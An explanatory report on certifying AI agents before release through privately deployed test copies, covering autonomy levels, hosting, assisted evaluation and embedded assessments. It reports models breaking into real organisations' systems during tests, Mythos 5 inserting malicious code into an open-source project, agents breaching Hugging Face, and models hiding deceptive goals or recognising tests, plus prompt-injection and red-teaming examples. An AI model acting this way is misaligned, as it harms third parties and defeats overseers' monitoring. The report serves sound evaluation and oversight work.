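# Certifying AI agents before release by testing a privately deployed copy

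## What a privately deployed test agent is

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that acts in an environment through tools such as a web browser or a payment service. A private test agent is a working copy of an unreleased agent that the developer runs for an outside evaluator and keeps closed to the public. For example, a company might build an agent that books travel. The user enters a destination, dates and a budget, and the agent searches for flights, compares hotels, fills in the passenger's details and pays. Some weeks before launch, the company opens a copy to a single testing body. The testers send it their own requests, covering both ordinary bookings and difficult cases, such as a fare that doubles at the checkout or a hotel page with hidden text instructing the agent to send the passport number elsewhere. They record whether the agent stops for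 the user's consent before it spends money. If the results satisfy them, they might issue a certificate, which is a third party's statement that a specified agent met stated requirements in a stated environment.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) suggested that a developer give a third-party body "an operational agent privately deployed for testing purposes" and a written case for how the agent behaves. The body would then issue a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may operate.

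An operational agent takes a request, calls its tools, changes something in its environment and continues until the task ends, and the evaluator can watch all of this. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that reading an agent's source code is an easy and fairly safe first check, but code does not capture how the agent and its user interact. Much of what a buyer wants to know about a travel agent is when it asks the user questions, what it asks, and what it does if the user doesn't answer.

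"Privately" refers to who can use the agent, not to what the agent can reach. A travel agent under private test can still book a real room if it has a live payment card and an open internet connection. In July 2026 the developer Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions had ruled out internet access, but according to *Safe, as They See It*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026), a partner had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Containing an agent requires separate engineering from keeping the public out, such as imitation websites, dummy cards and a network with no outside connection.

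### The model and the agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, the developer adds a scaffold, which is the code around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and keeps its memory. The developer also decides which tools the agent has and what it may do with them without being asked. The same model can behave differently if the scaffold, tools or permissions change.

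OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early example, in which an outside tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the literature, molecules and the web, planning chemical synthesis, and checking whether a compound is for sale. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found alternative compounds that were available to buy. OpenAI noted that the same procedure could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. Testing GPT-4 only through a chat window would probably not have revealed this.

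Less dramatic changes also affect performance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which calls the scaffold a "harness", reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when the scaffold used compaction, which preserves the relevant context as a run grows. It also cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget tested.

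Permissions are a separate matter because they determine how much harm a mistake can do. Brinsa compares an assistant that drafts an email for review with one that may send the email, open attachments and carry out instructions on connected systems. Both may use the same model, but he argues that a single approval would hide the decision to grant the permissions that create the extra risk. Feng and colleagues similarly tie a certificate to the model, prompts, tools and operating environment, and hold that adding a single tool, such as one that can manipulate a database, may invalidate it.

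A test of a model does not certify an agent built on it. The distinction is easy to miss because evaluators often test a model inside an agent they built themselves. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, examined GPT-4 before release, its staff put the model in a simple loop that let it execute code, reason in text and delegate to copies of itself. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes similar tests by government evaluators, who supply the model with tools, a prompting procedure and error handling. Such tests help show what somebody could build from the model, but they are poor evidence about the particular agent a company is about to sell, such as one that books travel. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own agent software, reasoning that users are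 likely to rely on that interface. This makes the tests more representative of OpenAI's own products, but not of the many agents other firms build on its models.

### Where the copy runs

The choice of whose computers run the private copy determines what each side can see. The table shows the usual access under three arrangements, though contracts can change any entry.

| Host | Who sees the agent's internals | Who sees the test tasks | Who sees the logs |
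|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | The developer; the evaluator sees what the developer opens to it | The evaluator, and the developer unless it agrees not to record them | The developer can record everything; the evaluator keeps what it receives |
| Evaluator's servers | Both, since the evaluator holds the model and the scaffold | The evaluator | The evaluator, which decides what to pass back |
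| Secure facility that both trust | The developer; the evaluator as far as the facility's rules allow | The evaluator; the developer as far as the rules allow | Both inside the facility, under rules on what may leave |

Hosting by the developer asks the least of the developer. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would want, stay on the developer's machines. The evaluator bears a risk, because its test tasks pass through those machines in readable form. A developer that kept the tasks could train the next version on them, perhaps unintentionally, and the tests would then measure what the model had memorized. The AI Security Institute therefore wants non-logging guarantees from companies, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company has offered evaluators "zero-data retention where needed". A remote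 evaluator has little means of checking that a developer keeps such promises.

In a common variant, the model stays with the developer while the scaffold and tools run on the evaluator's machines, so the evaluator records every tool call and result itself. It needs the developer's help to record the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI has given several organisations direct access to that text.

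If the evaluator hosts the whole agent, the tasks are safe, but the developer has to trust an outside body with its most valuable property. The precautions that the AI Security Institute (AISI) takes in its existing work suggest what a developer would demand. AISI runs penetration tests on its own systems, restricts information to named staff, and gives each company and each testing exercise a code name. Few private evaluators could match a government's security staff, and a private evaluator would also need the hardware to run a frontier model.

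A secure facility is meant to let the developer bring the agent and the evaluator bring the tasks without either taking the other's property. The closest existing example is in the United States, where the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for the government. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments. The announcement doesn't specify who operates the machines there or who keeps the logs. A classified site also suits a government evaluator better than a private evaluator, whose staff may lack clearance.

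### Evaluation, audit, certification and approval

An evaluation is a particular test or measurement. OpenAI treats it as part of an assessment, a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. In an audit, an independent body examines a system or a company against set criteria, with a right to the evidence and a duty to report what it finds. An audit can cover much more than one agent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for instance, covers the safety and security practices of whole companies.

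METR, the evaluation organisation that grew out of ARC's testing team, said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It described its work on them as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". Its staff lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and they worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what they found. Nobody had formally committed to considering their results when deciding on release.

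Certification adds a verdict that others can rely on. A company can normally sell a product without a voluntary certificate, whereas a regulator's approval is a legal decision without which the product may not go on the market. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes, announced by the British Standards Institution (BSI) in October 2026, that illustrate the differences between evaluation, certification and regulatory approval. The first tests the performance of finished applications such as chatbots, with the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails in place, and produces an independent evaluation of the results. The second leads to a certificate, which covers how well an organisation identifies and controls a product's risks. The third is for high-risk biometric systems and follows the European Union's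 AI Act, which requires some products to pass an outside assessment before they go on the market. BSI can so far only help companies prepare for that assessment, because it is still waiting to be designated as an official assessor. None of the three schemes certifies that an advanced agent behaves in a stated way.

An evaluator can ask what an agent is able to do (its capability) or what it tends to do (its propensity), and the two call for different tests. To test whether the travel agent can book nine passengers across three airlines, the evaluator gives it the best tools and a generous budget, and a few successes may be enough to show that it can. To test whether it tends to pay without asking when a user writes "sort out the trip", the evaluator has to run ordinary requests many times under ordinary conditions and count how often it does so. A capable agent may still be cautious. Feng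 and colleagues start from the idea that developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

Testers therefore report an agent's tendencies as rates. During AISI's testing in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project whose developers had no part in the test. According to Brinsa, when Anthropic later replayed the episode, Mythos 5 started the attack 83 percent of the time, and newer models did so between zero and 13 percent of the time.

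A copy that suits capability tests may be unsuitable for behaviour tests. To find the limits of a model's capability, the AI Security Institute asks for a "helpful only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse, and for the ability to switch safeguards off. A certificate of behaviour would require testing the agent as customers will get it, with its refusals and safeguards in place. The published guidance is also uneven. A behaviour certificate would rest mostly on claims about propensity, meaning what the agent tends to do. OpenAI gives evaluators detailed advice on testing capabilities and safeguards and on comparing models, but it leaves propensity claims to a footnote calling for more work.

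### Testing before release since 2022

OpenAI dates its support for independent tests of unreleased models to GPT-4. The company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and eventually engaged more than 50. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines and gather resources without human help. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a named target, installing a language model on a fresh server and hiring a human through the errand service TaskRabbit. The versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating themselves. But ARC had neither the final version nor the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that a reliable judgement would require both.

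Governments became involved soon afterwards. Britain's institute began building its team in November 2023 and later tested models before their release. In August 2024 its American counterpart, then the U.S. AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes these agreements as the first of their kind. The American institute became CAISI, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST reported that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House settled a framework in August for testing models' hacking abilities, which was also voluntary. By October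 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a name that appears in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

Events in the autumn of 2026 showed how much this testing depends on consent. In September, AISI disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. The press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, citing a Telegraph report, says Washington dropped the request in October. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes the British AI minister confirming that the institute was testing the latest models, including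 Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

These exercises produce reports. OpenAI summarises outside tests in the system cards it publishes with its models, and evaluators may publish more after the company has reviewed the text. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests that began with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, continued with later models, and led to public reports. Before the AI Security Institute took its present name in February 2025, its staff explained that they stopped at reports because they judged the science "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function". Testing has grown a good deal since then, but it has not become certification.

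### The three views

People disagree about whether testing a private copy is enough to certify an agent. Feng and colleagues hold that a working agent and the developer's written case give an evaluator a sound basis for a certificate. Others think evaluators must work inside the company, among its systems and staff, and OpenAI has begun to let some do so. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to source code, training data and monitoring systems for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A third group emphasizes checks after release because agents and their surroundings change; Brinsa wants approval to be reopened whenever an assumption behind it fails. These views are partly compatible, and the people who hold them disagree over more specific questions: how much access and which logs an evaluator needs, whether an agent behaves the same under test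 as in use, how to protect both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's tasks, and who should have the authority to certify.

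## The case for certifying from a private copy

The case for a private copy starts from the idea that developers choose how autonomous their agents will be. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far the developer has designed an agent to operate without its user. They distinguish it from capability and from agency, which depends partly on what the agent's tools allow. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it works through thousands of sums without user involvement.

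A developer that has made this choice can declare it to buyers in a statement about the product on sale, and an outsider can check the statement by using the agent. The developer doesn't have to hand over its training data or the model's weights, so it gives up far less than it would by letting evaluators work inside the company.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI agent. At each level the developer must provide certain controls. The table's last column applies the levels to an invented AI travel agent.

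| Level | User's role | Controls the developer must provide | The travel agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user manages the plan, and invokes or approves each action | The user searches for flights; the agent suggests search terms and fills in a form when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent can hand control to each other and share a view of progress | The agent looks for flights while the user compares hotels; the user can take over the booking page at any time |
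| 3 | Consultant | The user can give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | The agent plans the trip and asks whether the user prefers an early flight or a cheaper one |
| 4 | Approver | The agent seeks approval for consequential actions, and the user can set the conditions | The agent picks the flight and hotel and asks only for permission to pay |
| 5 | Observer | An emergency off switch | The agent books and pays by itself; the user can read the activity log or shut the agent down |

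Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent contacts the user at both. At level 3 it needs information that only the user has, while at level 4 it has already picked a flight and needs the user to approve or reject it. An evaluator would have to tell the levels apart by the wording and timing of the agent's messages.

Products already on sale range from level 1 to level 4. Feng and colleagues used public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025 to place Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's browser agent Operator at level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. Their level 5 examples were research systems, including The AI Scientist, which automates research.

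A lower level gives the user more chances to intervene, but the user may not take them. People who see many requests for approval may start to approve them unread, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem at level 4. Feng and colleagues also criticise company safety frameworks that treat an agent as risky only once it can finish a task, such as earning money, entirely alone. They argue that a level 4 agent that needs a single click to earn the same money carries similar risks.

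### From submission to certificate

The autonomy certificate is a digital document that the developer stores with the agent's other data, so that people and other agents can look up the highest level of autonomy it permits. A hotel's booking agent, for example, could check whether a travel agent contacting it is supposed to get a person's approval before booking a room. Feng and colleagues also expect the levels to help engineers who combine agents. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might exchange so few messages that nobody could easily steer or debug it.

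Feng and colleagues call the written case that accompanies the private test agent an autonomy case. It argues, with evidence, that the agent acts at a given level and no higher. The model for this document is the safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. It has four parts. For a travel agent seeking level 4, they might look like this (the details are invented):

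- **Objective:** the agent never pays, cancels a booking or sends passport details without the user's approval.
- **Argument:** the payment tool won't run until the user presses a button on a confirmation screen, and the developer has trained the model to ask before the other two actions.
- **Evidence:** the code of the payment tool, and the results of 1,000 trial bookings.
- **Scope:** trips booked in English, through a desktop browser, on a listed set of travel sites.

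The evaluator then runs private tests to check whether the agent meets the objectives. If it does, the evaluator issues a certificate for the level claimed in the case. Otherwise, the evaluator tells the developer and asks them to revise the agent, the case, or both. If the agent or its environment later changes, the developer must repeat the procedure, though a minor update may pass more quickly.

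The case gives the evaluator something definite to test. A general-purpose agent can do so many things that an evaluator without a case could run hundreds of tasks and never try the one that matters. With the case above, the evaluator knows to look for payments, cancellations and passport details, and a single unapproved payment would refute the claim that the agent never makes one.

A working agent lets the evaluator check the developer's account against what the agent does. Suppose the payment tool is built as the case describes, but one hotel site keeps the user's card on file and charges it when the agent clicks "reserve" in the browser. The agent never calls the payment tool, so the confirmation screen never appears. A reviewer reading the code would find the safeguard intact, but a tester who booked that hotel through the agent would see a charge that nobody had approved. Feng and colleagues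 anticipate this difficulty, warning that an agent may struggle to tell which of its actions are consequential.

A weakness of the procedure is that the developer writes the objectives, even though the evaluator chooses the tests. A company could leave cancellations out of its case and pass honestly, but a customer would probably assume the certificate covered them. To prevent this, the evaluator would need the power to reject a case for being too narrow as well as for being false.

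### Other designs for a certificate

Aircraft regulation deals with this problem by making the regulator mainly responsible for the requirements. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s process for approving a type of aircraft so that it can be used for the most capable AI models. A government agency would draw up a "certification basis", a list of requirements for the model in its planned use. The developer would plan and run an experiment for each requirement. The agency would then repeat a sample of the experiments, much as FAA pilots fly a new aircraft themselves, and Salvador suggests that it consider not telling the developer which ones it picked. Over time, the agency could also build a private set of experiments. If the model met every requirement, the agency would issue a card listing the conditions under which the company could lawfully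 deploy it.

An evaluator of agents could easily borrow the secret sample and the private experiments, but the requirements are harder to transfer. Aviation requirements can be very exact. For example, from 400 feet above the take-off surface, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent. Agent testing has no accepted equivalent, such as a maximum rate at which an agent may skip a question it should ask its user. Salvador counts writing demonstrable requirements among the main obstacles to the scheme. The scheme also certifies only the model, not systems built on it, so it would not cover the travel agent's payment tool or confirmation screen.

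A certificate can also describe permitted behaviour more precisely than a level does. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose certifying an agent within an "operational envelope". The envelope lists the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the rules it must never break, the regulations that apply and its level of autonomy. Their example is a compliance agent at a financial firm, which may flag a suspicious transaction or file a report on it but may not approve a loan or make a trade. A cryptographic signature ties the certificate to one version each of the code, the model and the ontology, a structured description of the industry's concepts and rules that is used to generate the test scenarios. Changing any of the three invalidates the certificate.

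Under this design, an agent that passes at least 95 percent of its test scenarios is approved. One that passes between 80 and 95 percent needs a senior person's agreement before use, and one that scores lower is rejected. A single pass rate is a poor fit for rules that an agent must never break, because an agent that fails 50 of 1,000 scenarios is approved whether those failures were arithmetic slips or loans it had no authority to approve.

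Tuan and Sanyal tested their method of generating scenarios in a pilot study, but they acknowledge that the study didn't validate the requirements for the certificate. One requirement is that the scenarios cover at least 95 percent of the applicable regulations. In the pilot, their method covered 48.3 percent of a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1 percent for a method based on invented user types. It was not reliably better than simply asking a language model for scenarios. When they planted 25 faults in agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, their method's scenarios exposed 40 percent of the faults on average.

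The two schemes also number their levels differently. Level 3 is the highest in Tuan and Sanyal's scheme, and an agent at that level acts alone within its envelope and reports afterwards. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, a level 3 agent consults its user throughout, so a buyer who saw only "certified at level 3" could badly misjudge the product.

Anyone relying on a certificate also needs to know that it is genuine and belongs to the agent they are dealing with. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses systems for making, verifying and revoking such certificates, and compares them to the certificates that let a web browser confirm who controls a site. Each certificate would attach to an agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, history and tools, because two copies of the same product can behave differently. The suggested claims include the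 level of autonomy an agent is authorised to use, the tools it can reach and how it handles sensitive information.

Chan and colleagues would limit a certificate to claims that current science can support, and they doubt that anyone can yet give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. They also describe how certification failed at TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy certificates to websites but often did none of the checks it claimed to do. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, apparently because less trustworthy sites were more eager to buy the seal. Chan and colleagues suggest oversight of certifiers and disclosure of their methods. Testing a private copy would help only if the evaluator did the testing it claimed to do and others could find out how.

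### Assisted evaluation

An evaluator still needs a way to determine an agent's level. Ordinary benchmarks measure how many tasks an agent completes, but they don't directly measure how much it involves its user. Feng and colleagues therefore sketch a procedure called assisted evaluation, in which a user stands by to help the agent. The user may be a person or another AI agent.

The evaluator first sets a pass mark and runs the agent with no help. If the agent reaches the mark, the evaluator rates it at level 5. If it falls short, the user approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4. If that isn't enough, the user also gives advice and preferences, as at level 3, and so on down the scale. The user records the help given, and the evaluator uses this record to assign the level at which the agent first passes.

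Suppose an evaluator gives the travel agent 50 tasks and sets the pass mark at 80 percent, or 40 tasks. The figures in this example are invented.

| Help from the user | Level if the agent passes | Tasks completed | Success rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 31 of 50 | 62% | 48% to 74% |
| Approvals only | 4 | 38 of 50 | 76% | 63% to 86% |
| Approvals and consultation | 3 | 43 of 50 | 86% | 74% to 93% |

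The agent first passes in the third round, so the evaluator rates it at level 3. But 50 tasks are only a sample of the trips that customers will request, and another 50 would give a somewhat different score. The last column therefore gives the range of underlying success rates that fit each result. It is calculated with a standard formula (the Wilson interval), which assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the agent's work.

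The first interval lies entirely below 80 percent, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the agent doesn't reach the mark alone, which rules out level 5. The other two intervals both include 80 percent, so the test doesn't settle whether the agent belongs at level 4, level 3 or lower. With approvals alone, its real success rate could be as high as 86 percent, which would put it at level 4. With consultation, the real rate could be as low as 74 percent, which would mean it needs more help than level 3 provides.

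More tasks would narrow the ranges. If the agent kept succeeding 86 percent of the time with consultation, the evaluator would need about 170 tasks to place the whole range above the pass mark. Showing that approvals alone are insufficient would take about 385 tasks at a success rate of 76 percent. The agent could also pass by luck, since each round gives it a new chance. An agent with a true success rate of 75 percent would complete 40 or more of 50 tasks about a quarter of the time.

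Each round also takes time from the people playing the user, and an agent at level 1 would need five rounds. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and then moving up or down. Using an AI agent as the user would save people more time, but a simulated traveller may read every request more carefully than a person booking a holiday on a phone.

### The help an agent needs and the freedom it takes

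Assisted evaluation has a more basic problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. The certificate is supposed to limit how much an agent does without its user, but the procedure measures how much help the agent needs to succeed. Feng and colleagues switch between the two when they write that an evaluation should measure the involvement "requested by an agent" but have their procedure look for the "minimum level of user involvement needed" to reach the pass mark.

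An agent may be able to do more without help than its developer lets it do, or less. For example, an AI travel agent might be able to book almost any trip correctly on its own, but be built to ask the customer before it pays. The first round tests what the agent can do alone, so its rating would depend on how the evaluator handles that question. If the evaluator turns the question off, or lets the agent go ahead when nobody answers, the agent completes 45 of 50 tasks and receives level 5, the highest rating, even though the product asks its customers before every payment. If the question instead blocks the agent until someone replies, the agent fails the first round and probably passes the second, which gives the correct rating of level 4.

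The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A careless agent might book the wrong trip more often than not, without ever asking its user anything. It completes 20 tasks alone and 42 when the tester steps in with advice, so the procedure rates it at level 3. Customers wouldn't know that they had to step in, because the certificate would suggest that the agent consults them, when it actually spends their money without asking.

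A careful evaluator might notice this in the record of the user's help. Feng and colleagues also present the method only as an early sketch. They start from the idea that autonomy is separate from capability, which suggests a different test. The evaluator could set up tasks in which the agent should stop at known points, such as before a payment, and count how often it stops, whether or not it goes on to complete the booking.

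OpenAI already does something similar. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT Agent, which can use a web browser, run code and work with a user's other applications. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports the agent's "confirmation recall", the share of relevant actions for which it correctly asked the user to confirm first. Recall was 91 percent overall and higher for the most serious actions, at 100 percent for completing financial transactions and 99.9 percent for sending high-stakes messages. OpenAI considers the overall figure an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but an outside evaluator with a private copy could repeat the measurements.

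This measure also shows how demanding an autonomy certificate would be. An agent that asked 91 percent of the time would ask at all ten required points in a task in only about 39 percent of runs, assuming the points were independent. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, since 100 payments without a missed confirmation are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent. Feng and colleagues want the case to establish that an agent acts at its level "and no higher", but they don't specify how many exceptions an evaluator should tolerate.

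### What tests of working products have found

No evaluator is known to have tested a frontier agent for an autonomy certificate, so the evidence for private copies comes from other kinds of testing. Much of it comes from security testing, in which testers try to make a product do something its developer has forbidden. Giving outside testers access to a model is already a familiar arrangement. OpenAI says it gives outside assessors access by default to models intended to be public or ready for production, and grants deeper access when an evaluation needs it.

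The clearest pre-release example is ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave 16 experienced testers, each with a doctorate relevant to biosafety, access to a pre-release version through the product's web interface. They tried to get past its safeguards against biological misuse and made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk threshold. Before launch, OpenAI either fixed the cause or decided on review that the content was allowed, but it doesn't say how many submissions fell into each group. The research organisation FAR.AI tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which bypassed some but not all of its defences. The 16 testers worked with early versions of some safeguards, so their results apply only loosely to the released product.

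The same document shows why an evaluator would want to test the complete product. In one set of tests, attackers tried to make the agent find sensitive data and send it to them. It resisted 67 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for an earlier OpenAI agent. Those tests covered only the model's behaviour, but the released product also had automated monitors, confirmation requests and a "watch mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as banking sites, when the user stopped paying attention. The model's score therefore doesn't show how often an attack would succeed against the released product. Testing a full private copy could measure that, at least for the attacks the evaluator thought to try.

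The US institute CAISI also tested ChatGPT Agent and found two previously unknown security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other sites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

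CAISI at first believed the flaws were harmless because other protections blocked their use. The attack worked only when the team combined the flaws with a way of manipulating the agent itself, and it then succeeded about half the time. This is good evidence that testers need the working agent, since reviewers looking only at the ordinary software would have dismissed the flaws and testers with only the model wouldn't have found them.

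CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent is weaker evidence for testing before release. CAISI had early access and used it to learn how the system was built, but it attacked the released version, so the flaws seem to have been found when customers could already use the product. Early access may have sped up the later work, but the published account doesn't show that a private test would have caught the flaws before release.

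Britain's AISI began earlier, in May 2025, when it started attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It continued through the launches of both products that summer. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would find a weakness in a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen the prototype, and AISI would try again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI found the tests of the complete product especially useful because they exposed configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without triggering the moderation system.

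However, AISI had much more than a private copy. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and the ability to switch off some protections. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without this access. AISI's results therefore support testing a working product, but they also support the view that a private copy is too little access.

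Most of these details come from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the work as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's research, done in partnership with AISI, led to "concrete security improvements" at both companies, but it doesn't describe the flaws. An agent can also remain insecure after a flaw is fixed. OpenAI expects to work for years on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or email redirect an agent. A certificate could list the attacks an agent had resisted, but it couldn't show that the agent would resist new ones.

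Cases from 2026 extend the evidence beyond security to how agents behave in ordinary work. In AISI's tests that July, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real project, and the testers could see this because the model had tools and could act. Tuan and Sanyal describe a more everyday fault in an agent that screened a Vietnamese bank's new customers for links to money laundering. They ran it in "shadow mode", alongside the bank's normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. Using a pre-release simulation, they traced the problem to a setting that removed the accent marks from Vietnamese names.

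The account is brief and comes from the people who built the test, but the fault is typical of what testing a private copy could reveal. The fault was in the agent's setup for one country's names, so a general test of the model would probably have missed it. Under Vietnamese law the bank, not the agent's supplier, would have been liable for a missed match, so a buyer in its position has a strong reason to want the agent tested before use.

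## The case for letting evaluators work inside the company

Running the Vietnamese bank's agent on realistic cases revealed its fault, but other problems would stay hidden however long such testing continued. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces. They argue that such tests miss the risks that depend on how a developer trains, uses and supervises its own models.

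They are concerned with what an evaluator can't see remotely, such as how the company trained the agent, what it already knows about the agent's failures, how its staff use the agent before release, and whether its monitoring works. They accept that an evaluator can usually test the final version of a model remotely, and they leave such tests out of their paper.

### What a private copy leaves out

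A private copy is the end product of training, but some warning signs appear only during training. Drawing on work by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Charnock and colleagues describe models that appear to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. This behaviour can become more common partway through training and then become hard to detect, because the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. An evaluator with only the released version might see nothing wrong, while one with versions saved earlier in training could see the behaviour rise and fall and look for its cause in the training data.

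Errors in training can also affect how much an evaluator should trust the agent's logs. Anthropic reported that a technical mistake had caused rewards in 8 percent of one model's training episodes to depend partly on the model's private reasoning. Such rewards may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, whether or not it reflects what the model is doing. An evaluator who reads an agent's reasoning would want to know about such a mistake, but can't discover it by using the agent.

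The developer also has its own test results, incident records and staff, who may have used the agent for months. Some companies publish part of what they know. Anthropic has disclosed that it hasn't measured how well it screens its training tasks for bad incentives, and that the screening missed some problems before training began. Outsiders can't easily tell what a less candid company has left out.

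Staff often use a model before release with fewer restrictions than customers would face. It may have access to production code, training systems or its own weights. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal testing, when a certificate that took effect at launch would not yet have applied.

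OpenAI's monitoring before that attack shows why outsiders may want to inspect such systems themselves. The company had reported that less than 0.1 percent of its internal agents' traffic went unmonitored. But the monitors that read the agents' chain of thought did not run on the cybersecurity tests where the attack began. The figure may have been accurate, but outsiders could not tell from it where the gaps were.

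*Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of drawing a conclusion about a whole system after examining one part in isolation. It proposes four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper treats the first level as the best of current practice and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It considers the top two unachievable for now, so even a team working inside a company can't yet be sure that the company isn't deceiving it.

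Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) starts from the problem that models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it used to be. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to be able to examine and adjust a model's internals, as well as observe its outputs. Under its proposed parity rule, outside evaluators would get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators used, unless the company showed that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked as well.

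Apollo doesn't insist that evaluators work in the company's offices, and suggests that they could do sensitive work in a protected, isolated environment. Asking for deep access to a model is therefore different from asking to work inside the company. A better-equipped private copy could satisfy someone who wants only deep access.

### How an embedded assessment works

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work with a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises. Charnock and colleagues propose giving them about the same access as employees who assess similar risks. To check whether the company would notice a misbehaving agent, an evaluator could send harmless test traffic through the live monitoring system, ask the staff who handle alerts how quickly they review them, and compare the test results and the staff's answers with the company's written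 claims.

Evaluators could in theory do this from elsewhere, as remote employees do. Charnock and colleagues prefer on-site work partly because it can be safer for the developer. Remote access often means sending login details over the internet, and a thief might steal them from an evaluator with poor security. On site, the company can supply the laptops, supervise the visitors and stop them from taking copies away. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier that year. The key was for public models, and METR believes the thieves reached nothing sensitive, but a key to an unreleased model would have been more valuable.

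On-site work also lets evaluators examine the systems the company uses. If the company instead built a replica for outsiders, it would have to update the replica whenever its own tools or permissions changed, and the outsiders would struggle to confirm that the replica matched the company's systems.

Other industries already have resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and a federal bank supervisor keeps examiners at banks with assets over $500 billion. Those inspectors work for public authorities with legal powers, whereas AI evaluators have so far worked inside companies only with the company's permission.

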